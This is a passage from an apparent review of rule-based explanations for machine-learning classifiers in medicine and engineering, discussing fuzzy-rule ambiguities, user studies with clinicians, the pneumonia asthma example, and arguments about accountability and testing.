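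For a patient with COVID-19, the printed explanation is that F1 is high and F2 is medium, with the clinical interpretation "ground glass opacity pattern". Ground glass opacity is a hazy area in the lung where the blood vessels remain visible. Radiologists associate it with COVID-19, but that does not show that these two features measure it. The network learned from disease names, and a feature could help it recognise COVID-19 for other reasons, such as the X-ray machine that a hospital used for its COVID patients. To test the interpretation, radiologists could mark the images that show ground glass opacity, and the researchers could check whether F1 is high and F2 is medium on those images and not on others. Yadav and colleagues report no such test.

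The paper's examples also contradict its rules. Rule 24 leads to tuberculosis in the full list of rules but is interpreted as "absence of pathology" in the example of a healthy patient. In the COVID-19 example, rule 1 fires at 0.87 and rule 7 at 0.72. Rule 1 requires F3 to be low in the full list, while rule 7, as given in the example, requires it to be high. By the published formulas, a rule fires only as strongly as its least satisfied condition, and no value can be both low and high to any degree above 0. The two rules therefore cannot fire together, and the system described in the paper could not have produced these numbers.

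The rules also have limited influence on the diagnosis, because the final score is 70% the network's and 30% the rules'. Suppose the network gives pneumonia 0.8 and tuberculosis 0.2, while the rules give all their support to tuberculosis. Pneumonia still scores higher, 0.56 to 0.44. Whenever the network's lead is larger than about 0.43, the rules cannot change the diagnosis, so the explanation may describe reasoning that had no effect on the result. Adding the rules raised the best network's accuracy from 97.8% to 98.7%, or about 11 more correct out of 1,262 test images. This gain would not show that the clinical labels are right, since rules can combine features usefully even if the features are mislabeled.

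The published radiologists' ratings are too unreliable to support the labels. Yadav and colleagues report that five radiologists rated the explanations from 1 to 5 and twelve rated them from 1 to 10. All three agreement figures (0.847, 0.891 and 0.823) and all three acceptance rates for the panel of twelve also appear in the results for the panel of five, some of them for different questions. Two separate panels would almost never produce figures that match to three decimal places.

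### A "large" gene probe

Doctors can compare "high cholesterol" with published limits, but no such limits exist for the features that Wang and Palade used. They classified lung tumour samples by gene activity, which laboratories measure with thousands of probes, short pieces of DNA that each bind to matching genetic material. One of their rules is that if probes 40256.at and 33357.at are both large, the sample is "Cancer", with a certainty of 99.99%.

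The word "large" has several meanings in Wang and Palade's rules. They use 14 fixed curves from four grids, a total consistent with grids of two, three, four and five words, and they give each curve one of five names. If the curves are evenly spaced triangles, a rescaled reading of 0.8 is large to degree 0.8 on the grid of two words but to degree 0.2 on the grid of five. A reader can't tell from a rule's wording which grid it uses.

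The curves cover values from 0 to 1, so developers must first rescale the readings. If a probe's readings run from 100 to 500, a reading of 500 becomes 1, the largest possible value. If another sample has a reading of 2,100, the same 500 becomes 0.2, which is small. A doctor therefore needs the range of the original samples to tell from the rule whether a new patient's reading is large. Wang and Palade also acknowledge that several probes may correspond to one gene, and that several genes may bind to one probe, so a rule about two probes may not concern two genes.

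The rules' conclusions are also wrong. They label samples "Cancer" or "Normal", but every patient in the data had cancer, so a doctor who took the printed rules literally would tell some cancer patients that they were healthy. Of the 181 samples, 31 came from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, and 150 from adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the lung itself.

Wang and Palade trained on 16 samples of each cancer, which left 15 mesotheliomas and 134 adenocarcinomas for testing. Their three rules were 89.93% accurate, the same as labeling every test sample adenocarcinoma (134 of 149). With three rules of two conditions each, the rule set is excellent by the usual counts, but counting rules and conditions doesn't show that "large" is ambiguous or that "Normal" is false.

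### What a well-worded rule leaves out

Even a clearly worded rule may not give a doctor enough to act on. William Clancey raised this problem in 1983, after he had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The advice is sound, but the rule omits the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to the calcium in growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. If a seven-year-old had a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline could treat, a doctor would need to know that reason to weigh stained teeth against the child's life.

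Clancey also found that conditions in the same rule served different purposes. One rule about meningitis required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A student reading the rule could not tell that one condition was medical evidence and the other was common sense.

Clancey's criticism applied to rules that experts had written and could explain. When a rule is learned from data, it may be that nobody knows the reason for it. For example, the rule that used the step counts of children at a diabetes clinic may reflect advice that doctors gave after the diagnosis.

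Such rules also do not distinguish causes from symptoms. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues write that their program explains failures through cause and effect and reveals the underlying causes of degradation. But in the rule "if the outlet temperature is high, the compressor is degraded", the high temperature is an effect of the degradation. Cooling the air would not repair the compressor, and the rule does not identify whether fouling, erosion or a damaged blade caused the degradation.

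A worded rule also does not show whether a case is close to the border. "The temperature is high" describes a machine that meets the condition to degree 0.55 as well as one that meets it fully. A confidence printed beside the rule, such as 0.61, does not show this either, because it is an average over all the cases that fire the rule. Measurement error matters too. If a rule has a threshold of 580 °C and a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 2 °C reads 581 °C, there is about a 31% chance that the true temperature is below the threshold. Duch and colleagues discuss how to calculate probabilities from rules, which would let a program print this uncertainty.

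A diagnostic rule also gives a class but no action. In De Silva and colleagues' study of building equipment, technicians still had to work out which part to inspect after a rule raised an alert. Choosing an action requires information the rule does not contain, such as the cost of a repair, the danger of waiting and the next test that would settle the diagnosis.

### Getting readers and rules to agree

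Developers can reduce the problems with words by setting the curves with experts before a program learns the rules, as the kidney team in Naples did. d'Acierno and colleagues warn that choosing the curves takes great effort and both medical and technical knowledge. Their method learns crisp rules from data, turns them into fuzzy ones and, in the last of its six stages, adjusts the curves and, if necessary, the rule weights. That stage can change curves already agreed with experts, so a developer who wants to keep those curves needs to leave them out of the adjustment.

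Rules can lose accuracy when the meanings of their words are fixed. If the membership curve for "low" oil temperature peaks at 60 °C and the curve for "medium" peaks at 80 °C, unweighted rules that use only this feature can separate two classes at 70 °C, where the curves cross, but not at 73 °C. If machines start to fail at 73 °C, the developer has to move a curve, add a weight or state the number in the rule. Engineers would probably find "above 73 °C" the clearest of these options.

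A program can also test whether readers would draw the right conclusions from the rules. Suppose one rule is "if temperature is low and pressure is low, the machine is healthy" and another is "if temperature is low and pressure is not low, the machine is healthy". A reader will conclude that pressure does not matter when the temperature is low. The program can replace the two rules with "if temperature is low, the machine is healthy" and count how many verdicts change. If few do, readers can safely apply ordinary logic to the rules.

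In fuzzy logic, simplifying rules can change the diagnosis. Suppose one rule classifies a machine as healthy if temperature is low and pressure is low, and another does so if temperature is low and pressure is not low. In ordinary logic, these reduce to "healthy if temperature is low". Now suppose temperature is low to degree 0.9 and pressure is low to degree 0.5, so pressure is also "not low" to degree 0.5. With the minimum as "and", the two original rules each fire at 0.5, but the simpler rule fires at 0.9. If a rule for "faulty" fires at 0.7 and the strongest rule determines the class, the original rules classify the machine as faulty and the simpler one classifies it as healthy. A reader who simplifies the rules this way would therefore mispredict the classifier.

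The vague words in fuzzy rules can avoid the sudden jumps of crisp conditions, but Hüllermeier argues that much of this benefit disappears in classification, because the program picks the class with the strongest support. A machine just below the border is still labelled "healthy" and one just above it "degraded", however smooth the membership curves are. The reader benefits only if the program also prints the degrees of support, for instance 0.52 for "degraded" and 0.48 for "healthy". Duch and colleagues recommend trying crisp rules first and using more complex forms only if crisp rules fail.

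## Do clinicians and engineers understand rules and decide better with them?

A rule can match the classifier and use its words sensibly without helping the doctor who reads it. Researchers who test explanations on people have measured four different things, and the results often conflict.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of usefulness, or a choice between formats | People may like an explanation that misleads them |
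| Self-reported understanding | Agreement with statements such as "I understand how the model works" | People may overestimate what they know |
| Tested understanding | Questions about what the program will do with a new case | People may know the program well and still not notice its mistakes |
| Quality of decisions | Correct diagnoses or treatments with and without the explanation | The result depends on how often the program is right |

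Most of the user tests of rules stop at the first two.

### How clinicians rate rules

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for the same predictions. The participants worked in intensive care and hospital medicine at two American university health systems. The research team included Mark Craven, who had developed TREPAN with Shavlik three decades earlier. The predictions came from a neural network that estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The team trained it on about 284,000 admissions with 55 features, many of them measured repeatedly during the stay.

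The first kind of explanation was a feature attribution. The second was a counterfactual, which shows how the patient's values would have to change to change the model's prediction. In one example, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure would have taken the patient out of the 5% at highest risk. The third was a rule from Anchors, which lists conditions that nearly guarantee the prediction. For the same patient, the rule required lactate above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, each at a stated hour. Room air contains 21% oxygen, so a nurse has to infer that the second condition only means the patient was receiving extra oxygen.

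Each participant went through five patients and rated every explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement) on three statements.

| Statement | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

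All the averages are positive, so on average the participants found every kind of explanation helpful. After adjusting for the patient, the order of the explanations and the participants' backgrounds, Brown and colleagues estimated that rules scored 0.21 points lower than attributions on trust, 0.18 lower on understanding of the model and 0.22 lower on understanding of the explanation. These gaps are statistically significant but amount to only about a twentieth of the scale. The attributions also had an advantage because their display included every feature that appeared in the other two explanations as well as their own top five. In a final questionnaire about each kind of explanation in general, the gaps in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant, and rules scored almost the same as attributions on ease of understanding (0.82 against 0.85).

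Of 38 participants who answered the question, 32 wanted to see only the few most important conditions of a rule. This conflicts with how anchors work, because an anchor's conditions keep the verdict stable only in combination. If a display shows two of four conditions, patients who meet those two may well get a different verdict. The program therefore has to look for short rules from the start, as genetic searches that reward brevity do.

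All five patients were at high risk, and the researchers included no wrong predictions on purpose. The ratings therefore show that explanations raised trust, but not whether that trust was justified. Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five most important features for each patient, and counted how many rankings changed after each explanation. On average, 0.81 rankings changed after attributions, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals. These changes measure behaviour instead of opinion, but there was no correct ranking, so a change could be for better or worse.

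Raw rules scored much lower than two other formats in a user study of the PRE-ACT model for arm swelling. Umbrico and colleagues showed people the model's output for four realistic patients as the raw rules that applied to each patient, as a radar chart and as a ranked list. The chart and the list both showed clinical factors that a program had derived from the same rules. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raw rules scored 2.06 for interpretability, the chart 3.45 and the list 3.85. For usefulness, the scores were 2.46, 3.33 and 3.82.

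The researchers recruited 30 people who were easy to reach and analysed the answers of 29. Some were AI specialists, such as developers and data analysts. The researchers describe the others as a group that included health professionals, clinical researchers and caregivers. They recorded nothing else, to protect privacy, so the number of doctors is unknown. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly from the others', which suggests that the rules were hard to read even for people used to such notation.

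The gap may be larger partly because PRE-ACT's raw output included all the rules that applied to a patient, whereas Brown and colleagues showed a single rule of two to six conditions. The ranked list also differed from the rules because the program had weighted the evidence, grouped 79 inputs into 29 clinical factors and dropped the thresholds. Umbrico and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effects of weighting, grouping and layout. They also did not test what readers could do with the list.

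### Why four physicians rejected a rule they understood

The most negative reaction comes from intensive care. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) designed screens for a program that will recommend ventilator settings. They showed mock-ups to four resident physicians in anaesthesiology and then to four intensive-care nurses at a German university hospital. One screen explained a recommendation with a simplified rule, shown as an if-then sentence or a small decision tree, that approximated how the program had reached it.

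The physicians read the rule correctly, and three of them agreed that it was easy to understand (the fourth gave no answer). All four nevertheless rated it unsuitable for clinical work and recommended leaving it out. They gave three reasons:

- The rule would make the program seem simpler than it is.
- Inexperienced users could learn rules from it that are wrong or that nobody has validated clinically, without knowing it.
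- A warning that the rule is only an approximation would take up further resources.

Three of the four also wrote that the rule could give a false sense of security. Because of these objections, the researchers did not show the rule to the nurses.

Four physicians are a very small sample, and their opinions were not independent. They belonged to the same research group, which was involved in developing the program, and they reached their conclusion by discussing it together. In an earlier questionnaire, future users had chosen rule-based explanations as one of five types to include, out of 17. People's views of an explanation can evidently change once they see it on a realistic screen.

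The first objection applies only to surrogates, but the second applies to any rule learned from data, because any such rule may be medically wrong. A trainee who saw PRE-ACT's rules every day could come to treat their thresholds as medical facts.

The nurses wanted less information than the physicians. They liked the first screen, which showed a warning about unusual input values and the program's certainty, but doubted they would use the more detailed explanations. Brown and colleagues found that physicians considered the explanations more important after seeing them, while the nurses' opinion did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses follow fixed protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do next.

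### Feeling that one understands and being able to predict

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's self-reported understanding matches what they can actually do. The participants were 45 Dutch adults, none of them clinicians, who imagined having type 1 diabetes and choosing their insulin dose. A program advised a higher or lower dose than usual based on factors such as planned exercise, alcohol, sleep and outdoor temperature.

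One group saw each piece of advice with a rule that named the deciding factor and the thresholds separating this advice from the alternative. For example, the rule might include that the temperature is below 10 degrees and that above 30 degrees the advice would have been a normal dose. A second group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been right. A third group saw only the advice. After 18 practice situations, all three groups had to predict the program's advice in 30 new ones and name the factor that would decide it.

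The group that had seen rules named the deciding factor correctly much more often than the other two groups, but was not significantly better at predicting the advice. It also reported understanding the program better than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, reported understanding had practically no correlation with the number of correct predictions (−0.007) and only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with naming the right factor (0.19).

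Each rule explained a single piece of advice, and van der Waa and colleagues think this is why people learned little about the program as a whole. A complete list of rules might have taught them more, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also had only about 15 people per group, so it could have missed a modest improvement in prediction.

### When the advice is wrong

A doctor who trusts a classifier more does not necessarily make better diagnoses. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 patients into two classes, 80 of them correctly, and a doctor accepts some of its classifications and reverses the others. Suppose also that an explanation leads her to accept more of them.

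| | Correct verdicts she accepts | Wrong verdicts she accepts | Her correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 70 + 8 = 78 |
| With explanation | 75 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 75 + 3 = 78 |

Suppose an explanation leads a clinician to follow the classifier in 92 of 100 cases instead of 82, and she is right just as often. If the classifier were right about only 60 of the patients and she accepted correct and wrong verdicts at the same rates as before, both with and without the explanation, the explanation would reduce her correct diagnoses from about 68 to 62. An explanation is valuable if it helps her tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, and a study can detect this only if it includes wrong verdicts.

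van der Waa and colleagues did so in a second experiment with 45 other people. This time the program's advice was right in only two thirds of the situations, because some of its thresholds were off. For example, the correct rule called for more insulin above 26 °C, but the program applied it only above 31 °C. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether it had been correct. A participant who read the rules closely could therefore have discovered that the program was unreliable between 26 and 31 °C.

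People who saw rules followed the program's advice more often than people who saw no explanation, and so did people who saw examples, but neither group made significantly more correct decisions. The effect of the rules on following the advice was barely statistically significant, and only after the researchers excluded one person who had rarely followed it. The effect of the examples was clearer. The rules stated the faulty threshold, but most people who saw them did not use it to catch the errors.

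In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician decided five cases alone and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and one in three was wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines consider it less suitable for such patients. Five experienced specialists had scored every drug for every patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

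Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with one of three kinds: a placebo, with no information except that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes; four features from the patient's history; or a set of prescribing rules written by two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The clinicians' average score without any recommendation was 0.357.

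| Explanation | Average score after correct advice | Average score after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct advice did not significantly raise clinicians' scores with any explanation. Wrong advice lowered them, most of all with the list of features, the only explanation for which the drop from the unaided score was statistically significant. Scores fell least with the prescribing rules, which fits the idea that a rule gives a doctor something to check the advice against, but the difference between the rules and the other explanations could easily be chance. With two correct recommendations for every wrong one, the average score would be 0.369 with rules and 0.362 without any explanation, a difference of little practical importance.

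Unlike extracted rules, the rules in this experiment were written by experts from medical knowledge, so they explain how to prescribe rather than how the model reached its recommendation. A rule extracted from a faulty model would repeat the model's error and might make it look more reasonable.

Opinions again differed from behaviour. Clinicians very familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations more helpful than others did but followed only 5% of them, while clinicians with no familiarity followed 34%. Clinicians scored low even when they decided alone, which suggests that they often disagreed with the five specialists about which drug was best. A "wrong" choice in this study therefore means one that the specialists rejected.

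### Can an explanation expose a biased model?

People often argue that explanations will reveal when a model has learned something absurd. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each saw two cases without help and six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw explanations.

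Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. For a biased model, they highlighted irrelevant areas, such as those where low bone density indicated the patient's age.

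| Help | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to 73.0%, the clinicians' accuracy without help. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this gain could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible, but even a gain of 7.2 would not make up the 11 points lost.

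A rule such as "if the patient is 80 or older, then pneumonia" might have worked better than a heatmap of bone, because the bias is explicit in the rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment gives some support for this. When the rules openly used race and gender, only about one in ten law students would have trusted the classifier. But those students already objected strongly to both features. A busy doctor might consider an age rule sensible, because older people do get pneumonia more often. Jabbour and colleagues did not test rules, so it is unknown whether a plainly stated bias would have protected the patients.

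Clinicians also accepted many wrong predictions in a smaller COVID-19 study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025). Ten Italian clinicians judged predictions of whether patients needed hospital treatment. For each patient, they saw a feature attribution, a small decision tree that can be written as if-then rules, and a readable probabilistic model. They preferred the attributions because these were simple. The tree agreed with the black-box classifier on 48 of the 50 patients, so its lower rating had little to do with fidelity.

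Each clinician judged ten patients, and the prediction was wrong for five of them. On average they agreed with 8.6 of the ten predictions (86%), so even if they accepted all five correct ones, they must have accepted at least 3.6 of the wrong ones, although they knew that some predictions were wrong. There was no comparison group without explanations, so the explanations may not be the cause. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best one.

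### What reviews of many studies add

The mixed results are typical. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected the performance of clinicians working with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and does not measure the size of the effects, but it does not support a general claim that explanations improve decisions.

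In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its wrong recommendations. In other studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust. Clinical experience may partly explain these differences. Two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice, and clinicians need medical knowledge to check a rule against it. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers stop aiming for more trust and measure whether clinicians trust the AI only when it is right.

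Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work. Most of the others used surveys or simulations, where a wrong answer harms nobody and participants may read explanations more or less carefully than they would on a ward. Twelve used made-up AI advice, as Jacobs and colleagues did.

A study can also make an explanation look more useful than it is by leaving out cases where the AI's advice is wrong, or by comparing explained advice with no advice instead of with unexplained advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance. In a trial described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of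 the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's verdict and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The explanation accounted for less than one point of the 6-point gain, and that part was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also read the scans under the three conditions in a fixed order, so some of the gain may come from looking again.

### How little is known about engineers

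All the experiments on decisions described so far involved clinicians or members of the public. The evidence from industrial plants is much thinner and mostly concerns opinions. The maintenance experts at the Malaysian power station approved of a network's rules, and the machining engineers in the study by Chen and colleagues rated written reports, but neither result shows that displaying a rule helps technicians find more faults or find them sooner.

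De Silva and colleagues came closer to testing understanding when they asked practitioners what action to take after an alert from a building's equipment. But they did not compare answers given with and without the rules, so the low score does not show whether the rules helped.

The clinical results may only partly apply to industrial plants. A mechanic can often open the machine to check a diagnosis, whereas a doctor may never learn what a patient had. Such feedback could teach engineers when to distrust a rule, although the volunteers in the insulin experiment received feedback on 18 decisions and still followed wrong advice too often. Engineers in different roles probably also have different needs, as nurses and physicians do.

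## Why are rules argued to matter where errors are dangerous?

The user studies give little reason to expect that showing doctors a rule will improve their diagnoses. But supporters also expect rules to let experts find faults before the classifier is used, show how it will treat unusual cases, give users reasons to reject its verdict, and leave a record that a patient or inspector can contest. *Fuzzy inference system with interpretable fuzzy rules* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls interpretable AI "indispensable" for trust in medicine. These expected benefits make different demands on the rules, and the evidence for each is different.

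### Finding a dangerous pattern before use

A classifier learns whatever patterns help it on its training data, and some of these patterns are harmful when the classifier guides treatment. Experts often know the reason for a pattern, which the data do not record. If they can read the patterns the classifier has learned, they can remove the harmful ones before anyone is hurt.

The standard example comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to treat more pneumonia patients at home. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained a rule learner on 9,847 of these patients. It produced rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, then high risk". For each patient, the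 program added up the strengths of the applicable rules for and against high risk. It classified patients as high risk if no rule applied to them.

The researchers also set how much more heavily the program penalized calling a patient who will die "low risk" than calling a survivor "high risk". The table shows the effect on the 4,352 test patients, 451 of whom died.

| How many times worse | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
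|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 (3.0%) | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) | 44.6% |

The clinicians wanted the death rate in the low-risk group to be no more than about 1%. Only the least accurate of these three versions met that condition.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared the rule learner with seven other methods, including a neural network with about 600 weights. When each model classed the same share of patients as likely survivors, the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point. Because the rates were so low, one model could still miss three times as many deaths as another. But Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need between 27,419 and 2.6 million patients to distinguish logistic regression, a standard statistical method,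 from one of the other methods.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learner trained on one of the project's data sets produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked them about it. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that learned this pattern and used it to decide who should stay at home might have sent away patients with asthma who needed intensive care.

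The project decided not to use the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression instead, which gives every feature a single weight. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it. The team could also have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but was deterred because it could not tell what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also survive more often because doctors treat them aggressively.

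### What the asthma rule does and does not support

A separate program, not the network, learned the asthma rule from the same kind of records, and Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had "certainly" learned it as well. The inference is reasonable, because a more accurate model would be unlikely to miss a real pattern that two simpler ones found. But neither of Caruana's accounts reports checking it. The researchers could easily have done so by running each asthmatic patient's record through the network twice, once with the asthma entry changed to "no", and comparing the two risks. That test needs no rules, but somebody has to suspect asthma first, and here the list of rules raised the suspicion.

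The case is therefore good evidence for training a readable model on the same data and having experts read it. It is weaker evidence for extracting rules from the network, which the team did not do. If they had, and had found the asthma pattern among the rules, they would have known that the network relied on it.

A readable model trained alongside a network can also miss patterns the network has learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up one curve for each feature and a few heat maps for pairs of features. It again found that asthma lowers the risk, and it found the same for a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease, probably for similar reasons. Caruana adds heart disease. The rule learner of the 1990s had found no such rules about chest pain and heart disease, although Caruana believes the network had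 learned both patterns. A team that had corrected only the asthma problem and then used the network would have been falsely reassured. The newer model doesn't consist of rules, so this example supports readable models in general.

Neither paper from the 1990s mentions the asthma rule, so the story rests on Caruana's later accounts. He co-wrote the 1997 paper, and the pattern's reappearance in 2015 makes his account credible. Both papers do state the general danger that, because every patient in the data had been in hospital, the models could only learn who survives with hospital treatment. Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A careful reader of the data description could have questioned this assumption without seeing any rule, but the asthma rule identified a group of patients for whom it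 was probably false.

To interpret a rule correctly, a doctor may need to know how the data were recorded, which the rule itself does not show. Ambrosino and colleagues report a rule that patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above 47.5 are at low risk. This threshold looks alarmingly low because normal values start at about 76. Cooper and colleagues explain that the hospital database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. If the rule learner used those zeros, the rule excluded young patients with normal oxygen and covered only those whose oxygen was abnormal but above 47.5.

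Correcting a rule can also take more than deleting it. The rule learner's models contained 90 to 427 rules and classified patients by adding up the rules' votes. Without the asthma rule, asthma would have counted neither for nor against a patient, and a young asthmatic with good blood pressure could still have had enough votes for "low risk". To keep such patients in hospital, the doctors would have had to add a rule from their own knowledge.

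### Cases unlike the training data

Duch and colleagues warn that nobody can check a black box far from its training data, and that this risk may be unacceptable in safety-critical fields. If the classifier itself consists of rules, an expert can read off its diagnosis for any patient or machine, but that diagnosis may be a bad one. For example, the rule "if the outlet temperature is above 580, the compressor is degraded" gives the same diagnosis at 590 degrees and at 5,900, where the only sensible conclusion is that the sensor has failed. Many crisp rule sets also end with a catch-all class for everything the other rules do not cover. In one of Duch and colleagues' examples, which sorts three kinds of wine by colour and chemical content, that class includes combinations that no wine in the data has.

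Rules help here because designers can see and choose the default for cases that no other rule covers. Ambrosino and colleagues set it to "high risk" because needless caution was the less harmful mistake. The IEC table for transformers instead gives no diagnosis when no row fits.

Extracted rules are much less useful for this purpose because the network may behave differently from them in unfamiliar cases, as it did for some of the extreme heart patients in Kodavanti and colleagues' tests. Rules that provably hold for the network on all inputs, such as Hayashi's, do not have this weakness, but Wurm showed how hard such proofs become for large networks.

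A plant can also guard against unfamiliar cases without rules about the diagnosis. A program can store the range of each measurement in the training data and withhold the verdict when a new reading falls outside it. The autoencoder on the Porto trains detects unfamiliar combinations of readings, and it could run alongside any black-box classifier. Unfamiliar cases are therefore a good reason to limit which cases a classifier judges, but only a modest reason to explain its verdicts.

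### Rejecting a verdict

A user may have information that the classifier lacks. Suppose a program reports a degraded compressor and gives the high outlet temperature as its reason, but the engineer knows that a colleague fitted a faulty temperature sensor that morning. She can reject the verdict without understanding the rest of the program. If the program had given only the verdict, she might not have connected it with the sensor.

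This works only if the stated reason is the real one. If the network relied on vibration but a surrogate produced the rule about temperature, the engineer would dismiss a correct warning. It also matters which verdicts she rejects. With two classes, rejecting a verdict means choosing the other class, which helps only if the verdict was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, rejecting verdicts reduces harm overall only if more than half of them were wrong. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, the verdicts she rejects must be wrong more than five times as often as the average verdict.

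When errors are dangerous, it is easier to justify overriding a reassuring verdict than an alarm. In the pneumonia program, with its cost ratio of 30, rejecting "low risk" and admitting the patient is justified once the chance that she is in danger exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3%, so even a slight mismatch between the stated reason and the patient is enough. Rejecting "high risk" is justified only if the doctor is at least 97% sure that the patient is safe. An explanation that gives users the confidence to dismiss alarms could therefore do more harm than one that leads them to doubt reassuring verdicts.

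In the experiments on clinicians and volunteers, people who were given explanations still accepted many wrong verdicts. The argument for rules is strongest when people have information that the program lacks. The experiments rarely gave participants such information, so they do not refute the argument.

### A record that somebody can contest

Someone may have to account for an error long after the diagnosis. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses that use AI, states that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. A patient who knows only that a program classified her as low risk has little to dispute. If the record shows that it did so because she had asthma, a medical expert can testify that this was a mistake.

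A hospital can meet part of this need without rules. If it stores the patient's measurements, the exact version of the network and its output, an investigator can run the network again and vary the inputs to see which ones affected the result. This record is more reliable than a surrogate's explanation, which can hide the real reason for a decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules, for example, hid their classifier's use of race. A company could record such misleading rules in good faith, or choose them because they look harmless.

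When a classifier consists of rules, the recorded rule produced the decision, so a dispute can turn to whether that rule was reasonable. Accountability is therefore a better argument for building a classifier from rules than for extracting rules from one already trained.

### The case for testing instead

Alex John London, a philosopher of medicine, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works against bipolar disorder. They use these drugs because trials showed that they help. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so an explanation that fits them is weak support. London concludes that hospitals may harm patients if they give up accuracy to get an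 explanation, and that regulators should instead limit each program to the tasks it has been tested for.

In a follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), some of the Pittsburgh researchers also called for models with the highest possible predictive performance.

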